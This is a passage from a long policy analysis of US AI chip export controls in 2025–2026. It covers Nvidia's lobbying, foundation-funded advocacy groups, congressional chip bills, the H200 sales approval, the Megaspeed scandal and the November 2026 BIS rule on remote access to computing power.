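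Nvidia has defended its sales more than its conduct. A spokesperson told The Wire China that commercial chips were no more of a security threat than jetliners or pickup trucks, and that Biden's controls had enriched Huawei. When Anthropic supported the diffusion rule, Nvidia accused it of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI", Fortune reported. Nvidia did not address the claim that researchers were afraid in either statement, and it is not known to have replied to Adler directly.

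The main foundation-funded groups spoke out despite any fear of doing so. The Institute for Progress published its two reports against chip sales that autumn and winter, and a fellow of the Foundation for American Innovation called Nvidia "a national security risk". Groups with foundation money can do this more easily than think tanks that depend on technology companies. If Adler is right, the people most affected would be those who decided not to write, and they would not appear in a list of publications.

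### How the groups presented themselves

The July 2025 letter presents the H20 as a threat to America's economic and military lead, and does not mention the danger of AI escaping human control. The groups had little need to change their language on chips to suit Trump. CSET's researchers were already making a national security case before they joined the Biden administration, and Jacobin objected to such arguments in 2024. In *AI and the American Dream*, his Senate testimony for the Hudson Institute, Feith (2026) also presents export controls as a way to preserve American advantages.

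This language has a drawback for groups whose funder worries about AI risk. If the United States must stay ahead of China, that is a reason to keep chips from Chinese developers, but it is also a reason to build faster at home and reject safety rules. Trump's officials made the second argument in 2026.

Open Philanthropy was probably already planning its change of name when it answered Sacks on 10 November 2025. It became Coefficient Giving within weeks, which makes the change look like a response to him, but an organisation of that size would probably need longer to prepare a new name. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its sister charity had also separated their brands before the attacks, and tax law is enough to explain why.

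A more direct answer is to claim independence. Horizon stresses that its fellows and donors span the political spectrum, and Open Philanthropy called its AI work nonpartisan. Such claims are more convincing when a group can point to other sources of money, but new donors can bring new suspicions. In the same week as the Defense Department's post, Crozier (2026) put "independent" in quotation marks in the headline *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. A group that replaced some of its Good Ventures money with gifts from Anthropic's employees would depend less on one foundation but be more exposed to the charge that it is allied with Anthropic.

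## Work in Congress

The groups that had lost the White House argument over chip sales had good reason to turn to Congress. BIS can change a rule whenever the president wants, as it did for the H200, but only Congress or a court can undo a law. A few officials around Trump decided export policy in 2025, while many members of Congress from both parties wanted tighter controls, and any of them could introduce a bill.

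A stand-alone chip bill needs floor time in both chambers and the president's signature. Supporters therefore try to attach it to the defense authorization bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. To block one provision in that bill, a president has to veto all of it. But party leaders and committee chairs negotiate the final text in private and can drop a provision that one chamber has passed, so a company that opposes the provision may need to persuade only a few of them.

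### The GAIN AI Act

Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the first attempt. Their GAIN AI Act would have made chip companies offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Senate put it in its version of the defense bill, which passed 77 to 20 in October 2025, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). That vote was on the whole bill, so it is a poor measure of support for the chip provision.

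In July 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation had organised a letter against H20 sales that made a similar argument, that chips for China take up factory capacity American buyers need. Nvidia denied that its exports left American customers short and lobbied, with White House support, to have the provision removed. The negotiators left it out of the final text, which the House passed in December, the same week Trump announced the H200 sales.

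Banks has since accused Nvidia of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill. That sum seems too high for a campaign against a single provision. Nvidia reported spending $1.25 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, which at that rate would come to $5 million a year on all subjects.

Part of the idea survived in a weaker form. When BIS opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026, it required sellers to certify that exports would not delay any American order. The condition relies on sellers' own statements, and BIS can drop it without Congress's approval.

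### The bills of 2026

| Bill | What it would do | Lead sponsors | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers first call on advanced chips | Banks and Warren | Left out of the defense bill in December 2025 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for a time and let Congress review other sales | Banks; Brian Mast in the House | Leaders have agreed to add it to the new defense bill |
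| Chip Security Act | Make companies track exported chips | Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster; Tom Cotton in the Senate | Leaders have agreed to add it to the new defense bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department control the rental of chips abroad | Mike Lawler | Passed the House in January 2026; the AI OVERWATCH Act has language on the same subject |

The AI OVERWATCH Act is Banks's successor to the GAIN AI Act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a ban of at least 18 months, originally two years, on selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern. Congress would also get 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association whose members include Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, called even 18 months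 "an eternity".

The ban would not cover the H200, which belongs to the generation before Blackwell. It would write into law the refusal to sell the B30A, the only big decision of 2025 that the groups favoured, and leave in place the decision to allow H200 sales, which they opposed. Congress could try to stop new H200 licences during the 30-day review. It has a similar power over arms sales but has never blocked one that way, because the president can veto the resolution and an override takes two thirds of both chambers. If the chip reviews work the same way, they may do more to embarrass an administration than to block its licences.

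The Chip Security Act is the bill closest to the groups' own research. In 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published its method for checking a chip's location, and members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025. According to Foster, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund has publicly defended the bill, and Americans for Responsible Innovation supports it.

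The committee's version of the Chip Security Act, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Acceptable mechanisms include location checks by software and "periodic on-site audits or inventories". The department has to require only one type, and it chooses which. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that inspections are of little use unless they are random or come at short notice, because the owner can otherwise prepare for them.

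The Malaysian case that CNAS described supports the objection. The chips spent only weeks in a data center before they were sent to China. A yearly inventory would have found them missing long after they reached China, while a daily location check would have detected the move the next day. Whether the act catches such smugglers therefore depends on a choice that Congress would leave to the Commerce Department. Emily Kilcrease of CNAS said in December 2026 that the department had lost technical expertise and that Congress would need to watch how it enforced the controls, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia scrutiny shifts US debate toward tighter chip controls*.

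Nvidia has made its case against compulsory tracking less credible. According to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America, the company privately told Foster that the bill's requirements were technically feasible while the industry was opposing the bill. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to run software that can track their processors for government audits. A year earlier, it had presented such software as optional.

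The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department stop Chinese firms from renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has published recommendations on its scope. The bill became less urgent in November 2026, when the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted much of this business under its existing powers. A law would still settle doubts about whether BIS may regulate cloud computing at all. Senator Dave McCormick has backed language on remote access in the AI OVERWATCH Act, so Congress may address the issue in that bill.

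A fifth bill, the MATCH Act, covers chipmaking machines. It would give allies 150 days to align their export controls with American ones, and it mainly targets the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. The Institute for Progress has a similar goal and demands a complete ban on selling China immersion lithography tools. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the Dutch government has a lot to lose. Negotiators replaced the bill's ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement to ask for American permission.

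### Research by charities, lobbying by their affiliates

Tax rules do not count a charity's nonpartisan analysis of a bill as lobbying, even if it reaches a conclusion about the bill, as long as it sets out the facts fully and does not urge readers to contact their representatives. They also exempt advice that a committee has requested in writing. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy could therefore publish its view of the Remote Access Security Act without using any of its lobbying allowance.

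Groups like Americans for Responsible Innovation lobby senators for their votes. When the chip bills came up in November 2026, the group's spokesman, Chris MacKenzie, told Reuters that the White House was the remaining hurdle and that Trump would face consequences for siding with Nvidia against Congress. The Center for Responsible Innovation, the charity that received the $3 million from Open Philanthropy, can supply research for that campaign but can do only a little of the lobbying itself.

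The lobbying group hires people who know the Senate. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation* lists Patrick Hayes, a former chief of staff to Senator Joe Manchin; Douglass Calidas, a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar; and Lisa Kountoupes, who once handled relations with the House for the White House. Hayes and Calidas had worked for Democrats, which may be one reason the group valued conservative allies such as the Foundation for American Innovation. An outside firm, Neil Hill Global Strategies, has also registered to lobby for the group.

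The group also has a political action committee, a fund that collects voluntary donations and can give them to candidates. ARI PAC (2026) filed a report in June ahead of New York's primary elections. The law bars charities from supporting candidates at all, so the sister organisation cannot do this.

In October 2024 Americans for Responsible Innovation reported $230,000 of lobbying expenses for a quarter. In the second quarter of 2026 Nvidia spent $1.25 million, more than five times as much, and Anthropic spent nearly $2 million. The comparison is rough because the group has grown since 2024 and none of the three figures covers chips alone. Legis1, which tracks lobbying, lists the group's subjects as AI regulation, the computer industry and consumer protection. It mentions earlier work on a law against intimate images posted without consent, the 2025 budget law and AI spending, but no chip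 bill. The filings therefore don't show how much the group spent lobbying on chip exports.

Nvidia's figure also leaves out a lot, including ITI's work and whatever Huang achieved by talking to the president. In September 2026, Nvidia and its rival AMD were also lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026).

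### Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have taken different sides. In early September, the trade association ITI asked the armed services committees of both chambers to remove the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts from the defense bill, arguing that they would weaken America's position in world markets. Anthropic supports all three acts and left the association over the letter (Curi, 2026, *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*). ITI responded that its members broadly agreed with the letter.

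Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Export controls were among its main subjects, and its lobbyists met members of both chambers as well as officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury.

OpenAI has moved the other way. In March 2025 it told the administration that it supported "strict export controls" on China. In June 2026 it proposed a federal framework with a single line on strengthening export controls, which did not mention China. By October congressional aides and lobbyists were telling Politico that the company had stopped pushing for controls on China (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*). Supporters of the bills had been counting on its help after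 the midterm elections.

OpenAI's silence has two likely explanations, and both may be right. One lobbyist said the company had seen that nobody wanted to challenge the president. OpenAI also depends on Nvidia more than it used to. Nvidia completed a $30 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026, and in August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for an Ohio data center that OpenAI will lease. Like Anthropic, OpenAI needs many chips and competes with Chinese developers, so its silence shows that a commercial interest in the controls does not always make a company fight for them.

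### The defense bill after the midterms

The three bills were in the Senate's defense bill well before the elections. Banks announced on 15 July that the defense bill included his AI OVERWATCH Act (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026), and reports that week said the other two were joining it. The Chinese embassy condemned the plan, warning of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By September all three were in the managers' package, a set of amendments that the bill's leaders agree to add as a group.

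The White House was less hostile than it had been in 2025. Curi reported that the White House had given technical assistance on the text, and in late October its officials sent comments on the chip measures to congressional staff, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s Next Headache*. Officials may give such help without supporting a bill, and can use it to weaken one. Senate Democrats did not trust the president on chip exports. When Trump met Xi Jinping in September, Warren, Minority Leader Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim held a news conference to press him on the issue, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

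Then Nvidia lost much of its standing in Washington. In early November, news broke that Huang had had a relationship with Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China get restricted chips. Huang stepped down, though Nvidia soon brought him back. The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026) reported that Banks and Warren called for Congress to pass the AI OVERWATCH Act and similar bills as part of the defense bill.

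House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke on 12 November of a "developing consensus" for limiting exports, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). His support mattered because House leaders help decide what stays in the final text of the defense bill. Analysts quoted in The Star's *How Nvidia CEO’s troubles, US midterms may tighten China chip curbs* (2026) thought Democratic gains in the elections would also help. But the new members would not take their seats until January, so the old Congress was still negotiating the bill.

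Some conservatives still objected. Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that lawmakers should leave out the chip provisions to avoid harming the American chip industry. Other conservatives supported the bills, including the think tank American Compass and Heritage Action, the lobbying arm of the Heritage Foundation.

The last approval came from Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which is responsible for export controls. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that he first signalled support for the measures on 3 December. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them. Later that day, Scott opened a televised hearing at which Huang acknowledged that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. Huang and Nvidia had denied this until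 the Justice Department brought indictments tied to chip smuggling in 2025.

As of 5 December, congressional leaders had not released the final defense bill, and neither chamber had voted on it. The GAIN AI Act was dropped at this stage a year earlier, but it did not have the agreement of the leaders of both chambers.

### Whether the groups drove the bills

The Chip Security Act is the best evidence that foundation-funded groups influenced Congress. Before the bill was introduced, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had explained how to check a chip's location and what doing so would cost. Without such work, Nvidia could more easily have persuaded lawmakers that tracking was impractical. The work contributed to the bill's content, but it does little to explain how the bill gained its votes.

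The groups had a lot of help in winning votes. Banks and Warren had their own reasons to oppose the sales, Heritage Action could reach Republicans who would distrust a group backed by Moskovitz, and Anthropic had a bigger lobbying budget than the groups are known to have had. Most of these supporters had also wanted tighter controls in 2025, but they could not save the GAIN AI Act once the White House backed Nvidia.

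The Huang scandal cannot explain everything either. It broke almost four months after the bills were added to the Senate's defense bill, and a House committee had already approved them. It probably mattered more at the last step, when the White House would have found it politically damaging to defend Nvidia and Scott had to decide in public. A fair guess is that the groups helped prepare workable bills and that events outside their control made those bills much easier to pass.

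Drafts and emails between congressional staff and the groups would show who wrote which provisions. These records may never become public, because the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to Congress.

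## Three decisions that test the groups' influence

Almost everyone who describes the policy groups' influence has a reason to exaggerate it. The groups want their grants renewed, Coefficient wants other donors to join it, and David Sacks wanted someone to blame for the public's dislike of AI. It is easy to check whether a group asked for something and later got it, but that proves little in Washington, where many organisations usually want the same thing. A stricter test has four parts:

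1. The group made its proposal before officials decided.
2. The proposal reached the people who decided.
3. The decision contains something that the group proposed and others did not.
4. Other causes do not explain the decision as well.

This test is hard to pass because private briefings leave few traces and a group can contribute to a decision that would have happened anyway. A group that fails it may still have had influence that nobody can show.

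### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, four months after the Institute for Progress submitted its advice. The public submitted more than 10,000 comments, so most ideas in the plan had several backers.

| Subject | What the plan says | Groups that asked first | Who else asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits | Add NEPA exclusions for data centers, speed up federal reviews and open federal land | Institute for Progress | Anthropic and OpenAI |
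| Location verification | Explore using location features on chips | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Members of Congress |
| Export enforcement | Work with intelligence agencies and check more chips in risky countries | Institute for Progress | Anthropic |
| Model evaluations | Test leading models for national security risks, together with their developers | Institute for Progress | Anthropic and OpenAI |

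The institute's requests on permits were early and detailed, but the companies wanted the same things and had more lobbyists. That March, OpenAI even proposed "AI Economic Zones" with faster permits, similar to the institute's "special compute zones". The Action Plan leaves out the most distinctive part of the institute's proposal, faster permits in return for stronger security. It does call for security standards for data centers, which is close to the institute's idea of a high-security pilot site, but they are meant for military and intelligence use.

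Model evaluations are even weaker evidence of the groups' influence. The government was already testing models through the AI Safety Institute set up under Biden, which the Commerce Department had renamed in June. Anthropic wanted that work to continue. OpenAI wanted a single federal partner, partly because it hoped to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Officials could have written this part of the plan without any think tank's advice.

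Export enforcement also had supporters inside the administration. The White House asked Congress for a larger BIS budget before CNAS endorsed the same figure, and Sacks was talking about "trust but verify".

Location verification comes closest to showing that the groups had influence. No chip company had asked for it, and Nvidia opposed making it compulsory. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had published a method for it before members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act. The idea probably reached the White House through that bill or through the public debate about smuggling, and in either case the institute's work had made it look practical. But the White House plan only told officials to "explore" it, and sixteen months later the government still did not require it for any chip.

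Dean Ball, who helped write the plan, came to the White House science office from George Mason University's Mercatus Center. After leaving in August 2025, he became a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy group. Open Philanthropy had given the foundation's AI work its exit grant a year earlier. Ball's later job is weak evidence that he had contact with the groups before the plan. He is also unlikely to have argued their case on chips, since he called its military rationale "a nice lie".

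After the plan came out, the groups cited it in their appeals to Congress. The plan describes denying advanced computing power to adversaries as a matter of national security. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* quotes this passage in asking Congress to keep chip controls in the defense authorization bill. American Compass told lawmakers that the AI OVERWATCH Act was "well aligned" with the plan. But the passage did not bind the administration, and BIS approved H20 sales to China the month after the plan's release.

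### Refusing the B30A

Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, and wanted to discuss Jensen Huang's request to sell Blackwell chips to China. *Trump officials torpedoed Nvidia's push to export AI chips to China* (Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan, 2025) reconstructs the decision from the accounts of current and former officials. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other senior officials told the president that the sales would threaten national security by strengthening China's AI data centers. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had helped lead the trade talks, also opposed the sales. Faced with opposition from nearly all his top advisers, Trump did not raise the chips with Xi.

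The Institute for Progress had published its calculations on the B30A five days earlier, so they could have influenced the officials, but no official is known to have shown Trump the institute's ratios or quoted them in the discussion. The officials' argument was a short version of the institute's conclusion. However, they didn't need a model of chip production to argue that better chips would help China's data centers, and Rubio had been a China hawk for years as a senator.

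The trade talks may also explain the refusal. According to Wei and colleagues, Washington was already preparing other concessions in return for exports of rare earth magnets. If the president could get the magnets without allowing Blackwell exports, his negotiators had little reason to offer them. The institute may have supplied staff with figures for their memos, but the known facts suggest that Washington might have refused even if the report had never appeared.

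Huang spoke to Trump often and ran the world's most valuable company, but he still lost when the cabinet members responsible for diplomacy, trade and export controls agreed with one another.

### Approving the H200

That agreement did not lead to another refusal when the H200 came up. News of early discussions about selling the chip appeared on 21 November. Three days later Lutnick said that Trump was hearing from "lots of different advisers" and would decide himself (Bloomberg's *Trump Weighing Advanced Nvidia Chip Sales to China, Lutnick Says* (2025)). On 3 December Huang discussed export controls with Trump, then told reporters that he did not know whether China would accept the H200 (Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips* (2025)). Trump approved the sales on 8 December, less than six weeks after the Busan meeting.

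Huang had far more contact with the president than any critic is known to have had. Lutnick told CNBC that Huang and Trump discussed the H200 more than a dozen times before the decision, Gill reports in *Nvidia CEO Reportedly Spoke To Trump*. Huang argued that Chinese developers should keep building on American technology. Lutnick's count may be imprecise because he was a cabinet member defending the decision, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate a chip company's access.

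A person familiar with the deliberations gave a more detailed account in Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). Officials considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to allowing unlimited exports that would overwhelm Huawei. They chose to allow exports of the H200 because they thought it carried less risk, as Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. American buyers would keep the newest chips and a lead of about 18 months.

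The officials' reasoning about Huawei conflicts with the groups' calculations. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said at a briefing that the H200 was six times better than the best chip then available to China, and that China did not plan to make one as good for two years. Both claims can be true, because the officials compared whole systems and McGuire compared chips. Huawei can match an Nvidia system by linking many more of its own weaker processors. But it cannot make those processors in large numbers, so matching one system is little evidence of how many China can have in total. The Institute for Progress had built its model around that total.

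Its H200 report came out the day before the announcement, after weeks of deliberation. The report could hardly have changed the president's mind in a day, but officials could have read the B30A report, which used much the same model, in October. If they did, they either rejected its emphasis on total computing power or thought a lasting market for Nvidia was worth the loss.

The conditions on the sales are another place to look for the groups' influence. In August 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which studies competition with China's ruling Communist Party, suggested limiting China's total computing power to 10% of America's. Adamson and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States had about five times China's AI supercomputing capacity that year, which puts China at roughly 20%. The committee's limit would therefore have left no room for legal sales. The rule in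 the Federal Register (2026) instead caps shipments of each product at half of what American customers have received. This limits H200 shipments rather than China's total computing power, and the limit rises whenever Americans buy more H200s.

Congress was more receptive to the groups' numbers than the White House. In a protest letter four days after the approval, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) cited data from Epoch AI, an Open Philanthropy grantee, and argued that total computing power mattered more than the efficiency of individual chips. California Insider's *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales to China* reported the Institute for Progress's ratios. But lawmakers did not need these figures to object. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley had sent a warning about export controls in February 2025, eight months before the institute's first report. A letter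 sent to Lutnick before the approval, and released through the Senate Banking Committee, cites that warning.

Huang comes much closer to passing the test. He asked for the sales in advance and met Trump, who made the decision, and the administration adopted his reasoning about keeping Chinese developers on American technology. A serious rival explanation is that Trump wanted good relations with Xi more than he wanted to please Nvidia. Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an Opening on Security Curbs* (2025) raised the question of how far Trump would go to steady those relations, and Trump said he had told Xi about the decision and got a favorable response, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). Even so, Huang's contribution is far better documented than anything the policy groups did to prevent the sale.

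### What the November 2026 rule does

Under the rule that BIS released in mid-November 2026, exporters of advanced AI chips need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data center anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing power (more than 12 million TPP) to certain customers. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

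The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 15,832, so:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data center can therefore provide such customers with 757 H200s, or about 95 eight-chip servers, before it crosses the threshold. With B300s, which have a TPP of 60,000, the limit is 200 chips, or 25 servers.

These are small clusters by the standards of AI training. Suppose a developer ran 757 H200s for a year at 40% of their speed on 16-bit numbers:

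757 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 9.4 × 10^24 operations

At that pace it would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the level at which the AI diffusion rule had controlled model weights. A Chinese company can still rent enough compute for research or a modest service, but it can't train a leading model below the threshold in a reasonable time. It could try to spread the work over many sites, so the rule counts "linked" data centers together, meaning those that share resources and balance work between them.

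Morrison Foerster points out that the licence requirement follows the chip. If a Malaysian operator buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese developer, it may need a licence for the change of use. Export rules often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content, but this requirement has no such exemption, so an operator cannot avoid it by putting the chips in a foreign-made server.

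Data centers that already served Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, when the rule took effect, to get a licence. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". BIS would find it hard to punish a company for renting out chips under its earlier advice, but it can threaten the company's supply of new ones. That advice, given in 2009 and again in 2014, was that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Morrison Foerster also calls the rule's assertions about whether earlier deployments were legal "contestable".

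Another part of the rule requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt, but the seller has to report the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore build in Malaysia more easily than a local competitor can. The diffusion rule would also have given it this advantage.

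The rule also tightens checks on chip factories. BIS presumes that an advanced processor from an unapproved designer is a restricted data center chip, so a factory such as TSMC needs a licence unless it can show otherwise. The rule gives factories fewer ways to show this, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. The presumption guards against the kind of deception through which Huawei obtained 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC.

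Finally, BIS removed most of the AI diffusion rule, including its controls on model weights. It kept the provision that extends its authority to chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they are sent. Few of the groups had tried to save the old quotas, so they deserve little credit or blame for this decision.

The result is close to the opposite of Egan and Heim's proposal to rent chips to China instead of selling them. Washington has licensed sales of up to 100,000 H200s to a single Chinese company, but if that company wants to rent 758 H200s in Malaysia, the data center's supplier also needs a licence. The two policies make more sense if officials wanted above all to keep Chinese developers from using Blackwell chips, which those developers could rent abroad but not buy.

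### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. It reportedly bought about $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware (Castro 2026, *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, ITIF). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals, which may include equipment that Nvidia had not yet delivered. Commerce Department inspectors visited a Malaysian site in 2024 and reportedly found hardware still in boxes. The unopened boxes do not prove smuggling, but they are a reason for suspicion because a cloud company earns nothing from servers it has not installed.

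The Commerce and Justice Departments later published a joint chronology, reported in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia added Megaspeed to its list of companies it would not sell to. That month Commerce agents checked Megaspeed's sites with Singapore police and interviewed Alice Huang, its former head. The Justice Department then took over the criminal inquiry.

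This does not explain why Megaspeed stayed off the Entity List for another 17 months, although the departments present it as prompt action. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that Commerce had been late. According to reports summarised by Rhodium Group, Commerce paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, then delayed the listing for months although Bessent and others wanted it. Trump suggested Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to review its chip inventory.

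The affair became a scandal in early November 2026, when the press reported that US intelligence agencies suspected Alice Huang of working for China's Ministry of State Security and of getting close to Jensen Huang to learn about Nvidia. He acknowledged a relationship with her and resigned on 12 November. No public evidence shows that she obtained trade secrets or classified information.

Huang was back within two weeks. Nvidia's board ruled out his return on 17 November but voted unanimously on 23 November to reinstate him. *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that information from senior US officials had left the board confident he was not a security risk. A committee of independent directors is continuing its investigation. *How did Jensen Huang return to Nvidia so quickly?* (Mathis, 2026) credits support from technology executives and a direct intervention by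 Trump. Also on 23 November, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List.

### Why the rule came out in November

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes export rules, but its own press release describes this one as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Rhodium calls the episode "Bessent's Commerce coup" and the rule the biggest move on technology controls of Trump's second term.

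The scandal is the obvious explanation. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to it. But the dates show that the government had started earlier:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The House passes a first Remote Access Security Act, which stalls in the Senate |
| January 2025 | Biden's diffusion rule limits the chips available to rent in middle-tier countries |
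| 12 January 2026 | The House passes a revised Remote Access Security Act |
| July 2026 | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 |
| August 2026 | BIS reviews remote access, and the administration starts work on a rule |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win the midterm elections |
| 12 November 2026 | Huang resigns |
| 16 November 2026 | BIS files the rule, and Trump leaves for Asia to meet Xi |

The August work matters most because officials could not have written all 132 pages of the final rule in the four days after Huang resigned. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the BIS review produced two lists of countries, one of places with black markets in restricted chips and one of places where Chinese companies rented them legally. The White House official who accused Moonshot of using banned chips had not coordinated the accusation with Commerce, an early sign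 of the split that became public in November. By the end of August, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported that a small group in the administration was preparing controls.

The scandal explains the rule's timing much better than its content. Commerce had shelved earlier drafts, and the president was about to see Xi for the third time that year. Without the scandal, he might well have waited. But after the reports about Megaspeed, which rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, leaving such rentals unregulated was embarrassing. The scandal also weakened Lutnick, whose department had been slow to act, which helps explain why Bessent could take over.

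The effect of the elections is harder to separate from that of the scandal because they came only nine days before Huang resigned. Democrats would control congressional committees from January and could call Lutnick to testify about Megaspeed. Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense oversight as part of the background to the rule. An administration that expects hostile hearings has a reason to fix the problem first, but it would have had until January, so the election alone would not have required a rule that week.

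BIS skipped the public comment period that usually comes before a rule takes effect, but it will accept comments until 19 January 2027. The groups therefore had no formal chance to shape the text, though they can still ask for changes.

### What the groups can claim

Several groups had written about remote access before August 2026. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wanted Congress to cover raw computing power but leave out low-risk software, and the November rule is also limited, applying only to advanced chips. In June a CNAS researcher called for cloud companies to verify who used their chips, and data centers now have to do so to comply. In the memo from the Institute for Security and Technology's grant-funded project, Tang and Tran called remote access a "path of least resistance" for companies that could not buy chips.

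None of these ideas was unique to the groups. The House had voted in 2024 to regulate remote access, when funded researchers still disagreed about whether cloud controls were a good idea. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* notes that BIS had been trying for 15 years to work out how its rules applied to the cloud. Customer checks were the obvious means of enforcement, since restricting Chinese tenants requires finding out who the tenants are. None of the groups is known to have suggested the threshold of 12 million TPP.

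The largest gap in the evidence is that no meeting, memo or draft is known to connect the groups with the drafters. Their involvement is plausible because Treasury and the National Security Council do not usually write chip regulations and may have needed outside expertise, and the groups employ people who have written such rules before. Anthropic's lobbyists did meet Treasury officials in the first half of 2026, and export controls were among their main subjects. The public evidence that Anthropic reached the drafters is therefore stronger than the evidence for any foundation grantee.

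Opponents of broad controls were no more successful. On the day Huang resigned, Castro warned in the ITIF article that Congress could turn an alleged Chinese spying operation into an American loss. He thought a broad law on remote access would create uncertainty for ordinary cloud services, and that letting Congress block chip sales would make even lawful sales politically risky. He wanted targeted enforcement instead, partly because he thought an American limit would help China do what it already wanted. In November 2025 Chinese authorities had reportedly told state-funded data centers to use domestic chips.

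The rule addresses part of this concern, since its threshold exempts small customers and American-owned buyers do not need the new country licences. But a foreign data center now has to trace the ownership of its customers and monitor it for changes. Castro's point about Beijing also has some force. Chinese developers who rent Nvidia chips abroad still write software for Nvidia, and some of those who lose access will turn to Huawei. They will also have less computing power in the meantime, because Huawei cannot supply enough chips to replace what they rent. The rule was already mostly written when his article appeared, and the article did not stop it.

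### Critics without the same funding

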